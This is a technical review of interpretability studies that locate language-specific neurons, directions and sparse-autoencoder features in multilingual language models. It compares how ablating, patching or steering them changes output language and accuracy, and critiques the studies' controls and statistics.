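| Languages suppressed | Languages the model fell back to |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
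| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the pattern as an internal order of preference among languages, but shared neurons could explain part of it. When French was suppressed, the model turned mainly to Russian, although the Spanish and Italian sets had not been directly targeted. Romance languages share many LAPE neurons, so suppressing French would have weakened Spanish and Italian too. Thai and Vietnamese were not among the 21 languages, so the experiment never targeted their neurons directly.

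Ablation usually sets neurons to zero, but that did not produce the effect, so Gurgurov and colleagues set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, which showed a similar pattern. The Swish curve in a Llama neuron never falls below about −0.28, so no text could produce a value of −1. At that value, the neuron adds its usual output with the sign reversed, which may push the model away from a language instead of just removing support for it. Without a run that sets random neurons to −1, it is uncertain how much of the fallback depends on the choice of neurons.

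### Editing the neurons behind a language switch

Another approach is to look for neurons that make a model answer in the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tested the chat version of Llama-3-8B on a benchmark that checks the language of every line in an answer. Across 14 non-English languages, only 35.7% of lines were in the right language, and most of the rest were in English.

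The confusion point is the first token a model produces in an unintended language. Replacing only that token with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced raised the share of correct lines from 39.9% to 73.3% (averages including English). One token often determines the language of what follows, which helps explain why steering has so little effect until a target-language token becomes the most likely next token.

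Nie and colleagues then scored each feed-forward neuron by how much it promoted the token at the confusion point:

importance = log p(token with the neuron's output) − log p(token without it)

The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the last layers. Some of them might also serve general purposes, so Nie and colleagues recomputed the scores in the multilingually tuned model and chose the 100 neurons whose importance had dropped most. Zeroing those raised the share of correct lines from 35.7% to 77.8%, while zeroing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important left it at 35.8%. The improvement therefore depends on which late neurons the method picks.

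The effect varied by language, with Russian rising from 28% to 89% but Korean only from 24% to 40%. The edited model came within 10 points of the tuned one only in Portuguese, Spanish, Italian and Chinese, although Nie and colleagues describe the two as on par for most languages. Naming the language in the prompt may work better than editing the model. Xie's experiment did this, and unsteered Llama-3-8B gave only 7% of its Japanese answers in the wrong language, whereas half the lines from Nie's edited model were still not in Japanese. The comparison is loose because the question sets differed.

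The edit reduced measured general ability only slightly. Accuracy on a multilingual sentiment test fell from 98.4% to 98.2%. On XNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the edit removed about 11% of the margin above chance. Nie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it doesn't degrade general understanding.

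The edited model's text was easier for a separate language model to predict, with perplexity falling from 25.8 to 21.8. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the text stayed fluent, but fewer switches between languages or more repetition would also lower perplexity. Both accuracy tests require only a short label, so they would miss most damage to factual recall or to reasoning in longer answers.

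## Two newer ways of selecting neurons, with opposite side effects

Zeroing 100 late-layer neurons in Llama-3-8B corrected the output language only when Nie and colleagues chose the right 100. Two methods published in 2026 select neurons in new ways. CRANE (January) selects them by how much they contribute to the model's output, and the distribution-aware method (September) compares the whole range of a neuron's activations across languages. Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA-2 also removed at least half of the model's above-chance score in English and Chinese, whereas patching the distribution-aware sets in Llama-3.1 left other languages almost unharmed.

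### Tracing contributions to the output

A neuron can fire mostly on Vietnamese text even if the model can process Vietnamese without it. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. This technique divides the score the model gives an output among the units of the last layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the input. The shares in every layer add up to the original score, a rule set out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

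Suppose the score is 6 and three units have shares of 8, −4 and 2, the amounts they supplied. If the first unit got three quarters of its value from one neuron in the previous layer and a quarter from another, those two neurons receive 6 and 2. An activation function passes its share back unchanged. Attention requires separate rules, which Le and Li take from *AttnLRP* (2024), an extension of the technique to transformers. A share describes what a neuron supplied in the intact model, which can differ from what the model would lose without it, because other neurons might compensate.

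Le and Li combine each neuron's shares over the tokens of a text, which gives one relevance value per text, and examine how the values vary over many texts in each language. They rank neurons by the kurtosis of these values:

kurtosis = average of (value − mean)⁴ ÷ (standard deviation)⁴

The fourth power makes rare, extreme values count most. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 0.8 on half the texts and 1.0 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, although its total contribution to Vietnamese is 90 times as large.

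The criterion may therefore miss neurons that the model always uses for Vietnamese. Le and Li describe kurtosis as capturing both how peaked a distribution is and how heavy its tails are, but Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that it reveals almost nothing about the peak and measures only outliers or the tendency to produce them. A neuron could rank high only because it responds to one topic in a handful of Vietnamese texts. Le and Li use the ranking only to find candidates, then ablate them to test whether they matter.

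### Ablating CRANE's neurons in LLaMA-2

Le and Li zeroed each language's set of neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They count each column of a feed-forward weight matrix as a neuron, which may differ from the definition used here. They don't report how many neurons they zeroed. They tested English on MMLU, Chinese on C-Eval (an exam in many subjects) and Vietnamese on Belebele. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of above-chance accuracy that each ablation removed, calculated from the published scores.

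| Set zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | – |
| English | 34.8% (53%) | 28.0% (69%) | 28.1% (75%) | 0.333 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% (51%) | 28.2% (67%) | 22.3% (all) | 0.475 |
| Chinese | 43.7% (10%) | 33.1% (16%) | 33.4% (31%) | 0.078 |
| Random, same size as Chinese | 43.8% (10%) | 31.7% (31%) | 36.0% (10%) | 0.153 |

Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, English by 10.6 and Chinese by 6.5. Chinese nevertheless lost a larger share of its margin above chance than English did, because it started only 9.7 points above chance and lost two thirds of that. Vietnamese fell slightly below chance, so the test no longer detected any Vietnamese reading ability in the model.

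Le and Li summarise each row with a score of their own, LangSpec-F1, which combines two ratios:

precision = target's drop ÷ (target's drop + largest drop in another language)

recall = target's drop ÷ target's score before ablation

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the Vietnamese set, the target's drop is 0.3722 − 0.2233 = 0.1489, and the largest other drop is in English, at 0.4579 − 0.3517 = 0.1062. Precision is 0.1489 ÷ (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.584, and recall is 0.1489 ÷ 0.3722 = 0.400. The combined score is 0.475, which matches the published 0.4747 apart from rounding.

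The scores are hard to compare between languages because recall isn't adjusted for guessing. A neuron set that reduced Chinese accuracy to chance and left English and Vietnamese intact would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.28, for a score of 0.44. The Vietnamese set scored higher than that even though it removed half of English's margin over chance.

The Chinese set did worse than a random set of the same size, scoring 0.078 against 0.153. It lowered Vietnamese results by 3.8 points and Chinese results by 1.6, whereas the random set lowered Chinese results by 3.0. Le and Li nevertheless state that CRANE scores higher than the baselines in every setting. LAPE's sets of the same size changed no result by more than 1.2 points, while some random sets caused larger changes.

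### Are the neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive"?

Le and Li conclude that the neurons they found are "language-selective but non-exclusive". The table strongly supports "non-exclusive", but "language-selective" is harder to judge because each language had a different test. MMLU and C-Eval mostly test knowledge, while Belebele, the Vietnamese test, measures comprehension of a given passage. Neurons that help the model read a passage in any language would therefore look specific to Vietnamese in this experiment.

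Comparing different ablations on the same test avoids the problem, and only the Vietnamese neurons show clear selectivity on these tests. The Vietnamese reading score fell 14.9 points when the researchers ablated the Vietnamese set, 9.1 when they ablated the English set and 3.8 when they ablated the Chinese set. The English score fell 11.0 points without the English set and almost as much, 10.6 points, without the Vietnamese set. The Chinese score fell least without the Chinese set.

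The English and Vietnamese sets may share many neurons, since ablating one did nearly the same damage to English and to Chinese as ablating the other. Le and Li describe comparing kurtosis between languages, but their published algorithm selects neurons by the target language's kurtosis alone. Under that rule, a neuron with extreme relevance values in both English and Vietnamese would enter both sets. Le and Li don't report how much the sets overlap.

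In the chat version of the model, zeroing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The effect was much more selective than in the base model, but LangSpec-F1 fell from 0.475 to 0.432 because Vietnamese also dropped less. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how much English depended on these neurons, so the amount of spillover depends on the version of the model as well as on which neurons are ablated.

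GPT-4o graded the chat model's open-ended answers out of ten. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese grade by 2.07 and the English grade by only 0.07. Ablating the English set lowered the English grade by 2.04 and the Vietnamese grade by 3.77. By this measure, the model's Vietnamese depends more on the "English" neurons than on the "Vietnamese" ones. Le and Li ran no random control on the chat model, so general damage could account for part of these losses.

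### Comparing whole activation distributions

LAPE records only whether a neuron's activation is above zero. If a neuron is positive on 60% of French tokens and 60% of Spanish tokens, LAPE treats the two languages alike, even if the positive values are typically 0.3 in French and 2.0 in Spanish. The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* keeps this information. It sorts a neuron's activations on each language into 400 narrow bins, covering negative as well as positive values, and compares two languages by their overlap coefficient:

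overlap = sum over all bins of the smaller of the two languages' shares

Suppose there are four bins instead of 400. French activations fall into them in shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and Spanish activations in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Taking the smaller share in each bin gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to an overlap of 0.6. The overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones.

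For each neuron, the method then splits the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between languages in different groups is as low as possible. Suppose Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.80, English, French and Spanish overlap with one another by at least 0.85, and no other pair exceeds 0.35. If Chinese is in a group by itself, the highest overlap between the groups is 0.80. Putting Japanese with Chinese reduces it to at most 0.35, so the method chooses that split and labels the neuron with the smaller group, Chinese and Japanese.

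The method keeps a neuron only if the remaining overlap is below a threshold, which was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, 3,626 of about 458,000 neurons passed. The smaller group contained one language for 2,972 of these neurons and several for the other 654.

### Accuracy in the target language and in others

To compare three selection methods, the researchers mean-patched each language's neurons and measured accuracy on Belebele in all seven languages and on MGSM, the mathematics test, in five. The table shows how many points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost, and negative numbers are gains.

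| Selection method | Belebele, on target | Belebele, off target | MGSM, on target | MGSM, off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| Specific neurons of Zhang and colleagues | 1.22 | −0.02 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Distribution-aware, one language | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

The distribution-aware sets did the most damage in the target language, with fewer neurons than LAPE's (2,972 against 4,587 over seven languages). On Belebele, they changed few answers in other languages, so their near-zero off-target average does not hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Of 37,800 answers across all the off-target tests, 153 went from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right. Patching LAPE's sets changed 790 answers, about two and a half times as many, although its average loss was only 0.07 points. LAPE's spillover is therefore somewhat larger than its accuracy scores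 suggest.

These results come from asking the same questions in every language, so the selectivity can't be due to differences between tests, as it might be in CRANE's results. But they don't show that the neurons do mathematics, because a model that writes poor French could fail a French problem even if it can still do the arithmetic.

### Where LAPE's spillover comes from

As described earlier, most of LAPE's off-target damage comes from neurons that the distribution-aware method leaves out. The table adds results for the neurons that only the newer method picks and for each method's whole set. It shows the average rise in NLL on Wikipedia text after mean patching in Llama-3.1-8B. The whole-set averages are calculated from the published results for each language.

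| Neurons patched | Number | On target | Off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Distribution-aware only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| All LAPE | 4,587 | 0.568 | – |
| All distribution-aware, one language | 2,972 | 1.198 | 0.006 |

The LAPE-only group is 3.6 times as large as the group that both methods pick, so some extra off-target damage is expected. But it does about 16 times as much, as estimated from the published selectivity ratios, which are more precise than the rounded damage figures. It also does less than half as much on-target damage. If every LAPE neuron were equally mixed, the two groups should have similar ratios of on-target to off-target damage. Instead, the ratio is about 200 for the group that both methods pick and 5 for the LAPE-only group. The same contrast appears in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, where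 the ratios are 239 and 3.

Spillover from a whole set therefore doesn't imply that each neuron in it serves several languages. This is also true of the LAPE-only group, where a few hundred of the 3,598 neurons could be responsible for most of the 0.021.

On-target damage can't be divided evenly among neurons either. Patching the two parts of the distribution-aware set separately raises the NLL by 0.265 and 0.295, a total of 0.560, but patching them together raises it by 1.198. For LAPE, the two parts add up to 0.368, while the whole set raises the NLL by 0.568. The likely reason is redundancy. If two neurons both signal that a text is French and either one is enough for the model, removing one does nothing, but removing both does serious harm. An average such as "damage per neuron", which the researchers use to compare methods, would assign each neuron half of a loss that neither causes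 alone.

Mean patching also helps limit off-target damage. The distribution-aware method favours neurons whose activations are similar across the other languages, so their average is typical of each language. Fixing a French neuron at that average therefore changes little on Vietnamese text. A LAPE neuron labelled Chinese, by contrast, may also fire strongly on Japanese, in which case fixing it at the average of six languages would disturb Japanese. The distribution-aware method thus selects neurons whose patching is unlikely to harm other languages. This selection does not by itself guarantee the large on-target losses.

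### The displacement-matched control

The displacement-matched control described earlier makes it unlikely that the on-target losses come simply from moving neurons a long way. The shifts ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations across languages, and shifting random neurons did about 1% as much on-target damage as shifting the selected ones. For Vietnamese, shifting the selected neurons did 242 times as much damage. Halving the shifts roughly halved the effect of shifting random neurons.

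The off-target comparison is less fair. On English text, patching the French neurons sets them close to their usual value. A random neuron behaves similarly in most languages, so shifting it two standard deviations from its French average also moves it about that far from its usual value on English text. The off-target damage was 0.013 for the control neurons and 0.006 for the selected ones, but the control neurons were also shifted further. The experiment shows that the choice of neurons causes the on-target damage, but not why the off-target damage is so low.

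### Chinese neurons that also belong to Japanese

Chinese is an exception to the clean results. Of the 403 neurons that the method links to Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, only 27 are specific to Chinese, and the other 376 (93.3%) are shared among several languages. Patching the 27 raised Chinese NLL by 0.009 and lowered the Belebele score by 0.11 points, so it caused no spillover mainly because it had almost no effect at all.

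The largest multi-language group has 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese, and patching it raised NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes the link to the characters that the two scripts share, as Tang and colleagues did for the overlap they found in LLaMA-2. The distribution-aware method puts the shared neurons in a separate category, but it has not found a set that harms Chinese and spares Japanese. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained for multilingual use, adding the shared neurons to the Chinese-only ones raised the damage to Chinese from 0.25 to 2.36, and most of the extra side effects were on Japanese.

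French and Spanish look more separable. They share 129 neurons as a pair, which is 13% of French neurons and 15% of Spanish ones, and patching that group did little damage. Patching the 780 French-only neurons raised French NLL by 1.208. In LLaMA-2, by contrast, ablating French neurons lowered the scores of graded Spanish answers by more than a point, though that result came from an older model and a selection method that included shared neurons.

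Training data probably affects the groupings too. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, the largest group containing English also contains French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B, which the researchers describe as heavily specialised in Chinese, the corresponding group contains only English and Chinese.

### English neurons with negative activations

LAPE would miss most of the 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because 70% of them have a negative average activation on English. Across all 188, the average activation is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages, which is why mean patching harmed English much more than zeroing did.

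Mean patching here works more like amplification than ablation. It raises a signal that is usually present in the other six languages and nearly absent in English, so "not English" would be a more accurate label for these neurons than "English."

A steering experiment supports this interpretation. To switch from English to another language, the researchers set English neurons to their average on the other languages and the target language's neurons to their average on that language. When they used only English neurons with negative averages, 75% of outputs were in the target language, compared with 15% for the 68 positive ones and 1% for LAPE's neurons. Using just 68 of the negative neurons still gave 76%, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the gap. For switches into English, the positive neurons worked better, producing English in 96% of outputs, compared with 71% for all the negative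 ones.

Patching the English set also lowered English accuracy by 6.56 points on Belebele and 12.0 on MGSM. If the patch made the model solve English problems in a language in which it is worse at mathematics, that could explain some of the MGSM loss, but the published scores don't separate answers by language.

### Why the two studies disagree

The distribution-aware method puts neurons that serve several languages into separate groups, whereas CRANE's algorithm appears to let one neuron enter several languages' sets. Kurtosis also favours neurons with extreme relevance on some texts, whether or not they behave differently between languages. This is probably the main reason for CRANE's heavier spillover, although neither study tested the other's method.

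The interventions could widen the gap. Zeroing a neuron whose value is steadily high in every language may do serious damage in all of them, while mean-patching it may do almost none, because its average on other languages is close to its usual value. But zeroing isn't always more damaging. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the distribution-aware neurons raised on-target NLL by 0.373 on average, compared with 1.198 for mean-patching.

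CRANE's sets may simply be larger. Ablating random sets of the same size lowered LLaMA-2's MMLU score by 0.9 to 3.3 points, which suggests that the ablations removed a substantial part of the network. But ablating a larger set doesn't always cause spillover. When the researchers loosened the distribution-aware threshold in SmolLM3-3B until it admitted 12,444 neurons, including the multi-language groups, the average off-target rise in NLL was still only 0.004.

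The models also differ. English dominates LLaMA-2's training data, so its Vietnamese may depend more on neurons that English also uses. The distribution-aware sets had similarly small side effects in Llama-3.1-70B, SmolLM3-3B and Aya-23-8B, but the researchers did not test LLaMA-2.

Vietnamese Belebele is the only test the two studies share. Ablating CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered LLaMA-2's score on it by 14.9 points, while ablating the 199 distribution-aware neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 6.8. Some of CRANE's extra spillover may therefore come from a stronger ablation. Researchers could test this by applying both selection methods to the same model, adjusting the number of neurons until Vietnamese scores fall by equal amounts, and comparing the losses on English and Chinese Belebele under both zeroing and mean patching.

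## Removing language directions and learned features instead of neurons

Zeroing a neuron deletes everything its output vector adds to a token's vector. Suppose a neuron's output vector has components along two perpendicular directions, one that marks text as French and one that the model uses for arithmetic. Zeroing the neuron removes both components. Removing only the French direction from the token's vector leaves the arithmetic component in place, but also removes whatever other neurons and attention units have written along the French direction. If side effects shrink when researchers remove a direction instead of a neuron, the mixing of functions seen in the neuron experiments was partly a result of intervening on whole neurons.

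Researchers have removed directions computed from average activations and directions found by a separately trained network. Removing them did little harm to reasoning or to most other languages. However, these experiments did not also ablate neurons in the same models with equal damage to the target language, so they can't show how much of the reduction in side effects comes from removing directions instead of neurons.

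### Computing the language directions

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed language directions from ten models while the models solved problems in 11 languages. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who ablated units at different depths.) The team ran 7,500 mathematics problems and their machine translations through each model. In every layer, they averaged the problems' last-token vectors separately for each language to get a mean vector m. Because the problems were the same in every language, differences between these averages should mostly reflect language rather than topic.

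They then split each language's average into a shared part and a language-specific part:

m(language) ≈ a + S × c(language)

Here a is one vector common to all languages, the columns of S are the language directions, and c holds a language's coordinates along them. The method chooses a and S to minimize the squared error, while keeping the language directions perpendicular to a. There are fewer directions than languages, so a layer has at most ten, although its vectors have thousands of dimensions.

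With the language directions scaled to unit length and perpendicular to one another, the intervention on a token's vector h is

new h = h − λ × S Sᵀ h

where S Sᵀ h is the part of h that lies along the language directions, and λ sets how much of it to remove. Suppose vectors have only three numbers, and the averages are (6, 1, 0) for English and (6, −1, 0) for French. The shared part is (6, 0, 0), and the second number is the language direction. A French token with the vector (5, −2, 3) becomes (5, −1.2, 3) when λ is 0.4. Its third number, which might carry something about the problem, doesn't change.

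In the main experiments, λ was at most 0.4 in the middle layers, so a single step left at least 60% of the language component in place. Steps in successive layers can compound, so three at 0.4 would leave about 22% if the layers in between added none of it back. In the higher layers, λ was between −0.4 and 0. A negative value amplifies the component, so −0.4 multiplies it by 1.4. Zhao, Guo and colleagues call this re-injecting the language information, and they do it to keep the output in the language of the question.

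### Accuracy on mathematics, commonsense and knowledge questions

They tested the models on MGSM, XWinograd (a commonsense test with two options per question), and M-MMLU (a machine-translated version of MMLU). The table gives average accuracy in percent for six of the ten models, before and after the intervention. The third column is language fidelity on MGSM, the share of output in the language of the question.

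| Model | MGSM | MGSM fidelity | XWinograd | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.4 → 58.5 | 90 → 91 | 65.1 → 70.2 | 52.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8 → 70.8 | 80 → 84 | 68.1 → 74.0 | 61.3 → 63.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79.6 → 80.0 | 27 → 27 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 71.2 → 71.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.2 → 85.4 | 27 → 27 | 85.1 → 88.0 | 73.9 → 76.2 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.7 → 48.2 | 84 → 84 | 63.9 → 65.5 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
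| QwQ-32B | 83.3 → 84.6 | 56 → 60 | 86.8 → 88.2 | 76.3 → 79.1 |

All ten models improved on all three tests. The average gain was 1.7 points on MGSM, just under 3 on XWinograd and about 3 on M-MMLU. Random guessing scores 50% on XWinograd, so Qwen-2.5-7B's gain of 5.9 points raised its margin above chance by about a third. Zhao, Guo and colleagues conclude that models represent language and reasoning as separable components, and that removing the language component improves reasoning.

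The largest proportional gains are small in absolute terms. R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's Swahili score on MGSM doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 correct answers to 16 out of 250.

### How much of the gain is tuning or chance

Zhao, Guo and colleagues chose λ by a grid search "to find the best results". They mention no separate set of questions for tuning, no repeated runs and no error bars. The search range includes λ = 0, which means no intervention, so the chosen setting should rarely score below the baseline even if the intervention does nothing.

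The MGSM results for Qwen-2.5-3B appear twice, once in the main results and once in a comparison with fine-tuning, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. After the intervention, the average rises from 56.36 to 58.51 in one run (2.15 points) and from 55.78 to 59.02 in the other (3.24 points). Results for single languages vary more. Japanese, for example, starts at 59.6% in one run and 56.0% in the other. The main results list this model's Russian score before the intervention as 60.8%, but this is probably a misprint, because the published average implies about 68.4%. With that score, the Russian gain would be about 5 points instead of 12.8.

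These differences correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in the average score. If the intervention had no effect and the grid contained 25 independent settings (the actual number is unknown), the best setting would still be expected to score about 0.8 points above the mean. Picking the best setting could therefore explain the 0.5-point gain in Qwen-3-4B and most of the 0.9-point gain in Qwen-2.5-7B, but it is a less plausible explanation for the gains of 2 to 3.5 points in four other models. The gains on the other two tests are larger, but those tests have fewer questions (about 200 per language on M-MMLU, judging by the published scores).

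The English results are another reason for caution. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the intervention moved the vectors of other languages towards English and barely moved the English ones, yet the model's English score rose by 5 points on XWinograd and 3.5 on M-MMLU. If English has little language-specific signal to remove, something else must have raised its scores, possibly the choice of the best λ.

Varying the strength of an intervention gives better evidence of a real effect. MGSM accuracy rose as Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed more of the language component from Qwen-2.5-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and QwQ-32B, and fell when they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ-32B. However, they did not compare this with intervening on other directions. Removing ten random directions from thousands would hardly change a vector, so a fair control would have to move each vector as far as the language intervention did.

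The results are therefore stronger evidence that weakening the language directions doesn't harm reasoning than that it improves reasoning. But they don't show that a model could reason without these directions entirely, because a model that keeps 60% of the language signal may still use it.

### Loss of language fidelity in the upper layers

Starting the intervention in the lower or middle layers raised accuracy in most cases and kept language fidelity stable. Intervening in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of reasoning and final answers in the language of the question, and the models increasingly wrote in English. This agrees with the experiments that found the neurons controlling output language in the last layers.

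Removing a direction common to all languages reduced fidelity most in the less well-supported ones. In QwQ-32B, fidelity for Thai fell from about 0.9 to below 0.4 at high strength, and fidelity for Bengali and Swahili also fell steeply, while English and Chinese stayed almost perfect. Zhao, Guo and colleagues suggest that languages with less training data depend more on the language-specific signal because their place in the shared representation is weaker.

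They describe the pattern as a trade-off, since Thai accuracy rose by more than 10 points over the same range of strengths. But the two curves may come from different modified models, because according to their appendix, the strength experiment measured accuracy in the middle layers and fidelity in the higher ones. If so, a user could get the gain in accuracy without the loss of Thai, which boosting the component in the higher layers was meant to prevent.

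For some models, the stable fidelity in the main results is weaker evidence than it seems that the intervention preserves fidelity. Before the intervention, the Qwen-3 models had a fidelity of about 27% on MGSM, the score a model would get by matching the question's language in only three of the 11 languages. A model that already works mostly in another language has little fidelity to lose. Qwen-2.5-3B is a better test because it started at 90%, and its fidelity was 91% after the intervention.

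### Comparison with ablating units in the middle layers

These results don't necessarily contradict those from Vicuna and Mistral, where ablating language-specific units in the middle layers lowered mathematics scores in English and other languages, because the experiments removed different things. The detection rule used on Vicuna and Mistral didn't compare languages, so it could select units needed for every language. The language directions come from differences between language averages, and the decomposition puts whatever the averages have in common into the shared vector a, which the intervention leaves unchanged.

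Ablating a unit usually affects every token, including those the model generates while it works out an answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues intervened only on the prompt and left the generated tokens alone. Their method section describes changing the prompt's last token, while their appendix describes changing all its tokens. A mathematics solution may run to hundreds of tokens, so the model did most of its written reasoning with its language signal intact. The earlier ablation also set units to zero and had no step to restore the language later.

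Both results can be true, because units in the middle layers may write both language information and information needed for reasoning, along different directions in the token's vector. Deleting the units would then harm both kinds of information, while removing only the language directions could leave the reasoning information intact. The results also come from different models, and most of the ten are newer than Vicuna and Mistral. Isolating the effect of removing units instead of directions would require zeroing language-specific units in Qwen-2.5-7B on prompt tokens only, then removing language directions at the same positions until the language signal fell by an equal amount.

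That comparison would concern language and reasoning, but it would not show whether one language can be removed without harming another, because the language directions describe the differences between all 11 languages at once. Testing this requires directions tied to single languages.

### Ablating learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train separately, to rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. For a token's vector x, the autoencoder computes the feature activations f and a reconstruction of x:

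f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Features far outnumber dimensions, but training pushes most activations to zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing, whereas a neuron responds to several.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features tied to one language in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They used translations of the same sentences in ten languages and scored each feature by

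score = average activation in the language − average activation in the other nine

For most languages, one feature in each layer scored far above the rest. They then removed the top two features from the token's vector with a directional ablation:

new x = x − (d·x)d

where d is a feature's direction, scaled to a length of 1. This removes everything along that direction, including contributions from other features that point partly the same way.

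Ablating a language's top two features in one layer raised the prediction error (NLL) much more in that language than in the others, though the amounts varied widely between layers. Deng and colleagues describe this as the loss of abilities in a single language. They measured how well the model predicts text, which doesn't establish that reasoning or factual recall in other languages is unharmed.

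French and Spanish are an exception, as they were with neurons in LLaMA-2. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating French features hardly affected Japanese in any layer, but it clearly raised the error on Spanish in some. Deng and colleagues attribute this to shared features, since the second-ranked French feature in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 was also one of the top two for Spanish. Their score allows a feature to rank near the top for both languages. For example, a feature with an average activation of 10 in French, 8 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere would score 9.1 for French and 6.9 for Spanish.

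Removing both French features together sometimes harmed French more than the two separate ablations combined. The effects on Spanish and Japanese were roughly additive. The distribution-aware neurons showed a similar pattern in the target language. Redundancy is again a likely reason.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) selects features without comparing languages. It keeps the features that are active in every one of 100 sentences in a language, then removes any that are also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens, on the assumption that these respond to punctuation, spacing or other things that all text contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language.

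Ablating the top two features raised the error substantially in the target language and had negligible effects on the others, with larger changes in later layers. This is useful evidence because the selection didn't exclude features shared by several languages, so a feature active in all Portuguese and all German sentences would have qualified for both languages. But the main analysis covers only English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, no two of which are as close as French and Spanish.

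English is the exception, since ablating its features barely changed the error in most layers. Even its top feature had an average activation near zero on English text. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features, so removing two of them has little effect. Deng and colleagues had excluded English from their ablations because it often behaves differently from other languages.

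The filter might also remove English features. The vocabulary contains many pieces of English words, so random sequences drawn from it could activate these features, and the method would then discard them as general. Another possibility is that the model marks English partly by the absence of other signals, which would leave directional ablation little to remove. The same model's English neurons suggest this, since most of them are less active on English than on other languages. Adding another language's feature to English text would test this better than ablation does.

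### Repetition, mixed text and changed answers when a direction is amplified

Amplifying a direction has more visible side effects than removing one. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two small models, with English paired with either Chinese or Spanish. From 20,000 sentence pairs, he found the direction in each layer that best separated the two languages, then pushed vectors along it in one layer at a time:

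new h = h + α × gap × d

Here d is the direction, the gap is the average distance between the two languages along d, and α is the strength. An α of 1 moves a vector by the gap. Srivastav tried values up to 30.

In layer 18 of Qwen, a push of strength 5 along the language direction turned English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters, while pushes of the same size in random directions produced only 2.7%. Llama was more fragile, and random pushes in its late layers also changed the language somewhat. These figures show that the direction matters for the choice of language, but not whether the side effects come from the direction or merely from the size of the push.

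In the final layer of both models, steering often made the output collapse into repetition while the share of target-language text stayed high, so measuring only the output language would have made the steering look successful. Srivastav says this happens consistently, but it depends on the steering strength. At a strength of 0.5, steering Qwen's final layer towards Chinese gave a repetition rate of 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 for one of the recommended settings in layer 17. Complete collapse came at extreme strengths, where steering changed the vector by more than its original length. Effective steering in layers 17 to 23 changed it by only about 10% to 40% of its length. This fits the explanation that the size of an intervention can itself do harm.

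Ablation instead changed the language of the responses. Srivastav replaced a vector's coordinate along the direction with its average over both languages, which is closer to mean patching than to zeroing. In the final layer, this cut the share of Chinese characters in responses to Chinese prompts from 89% to 17.6% in Qwen and from 93% to 26% in Llama, and the models switched mostly to English. Ablation in Qwen's early and middle layers left the share at 89%. Removing one direction did not fully suppress Spanish, which suggests that the models encode it along several directions.

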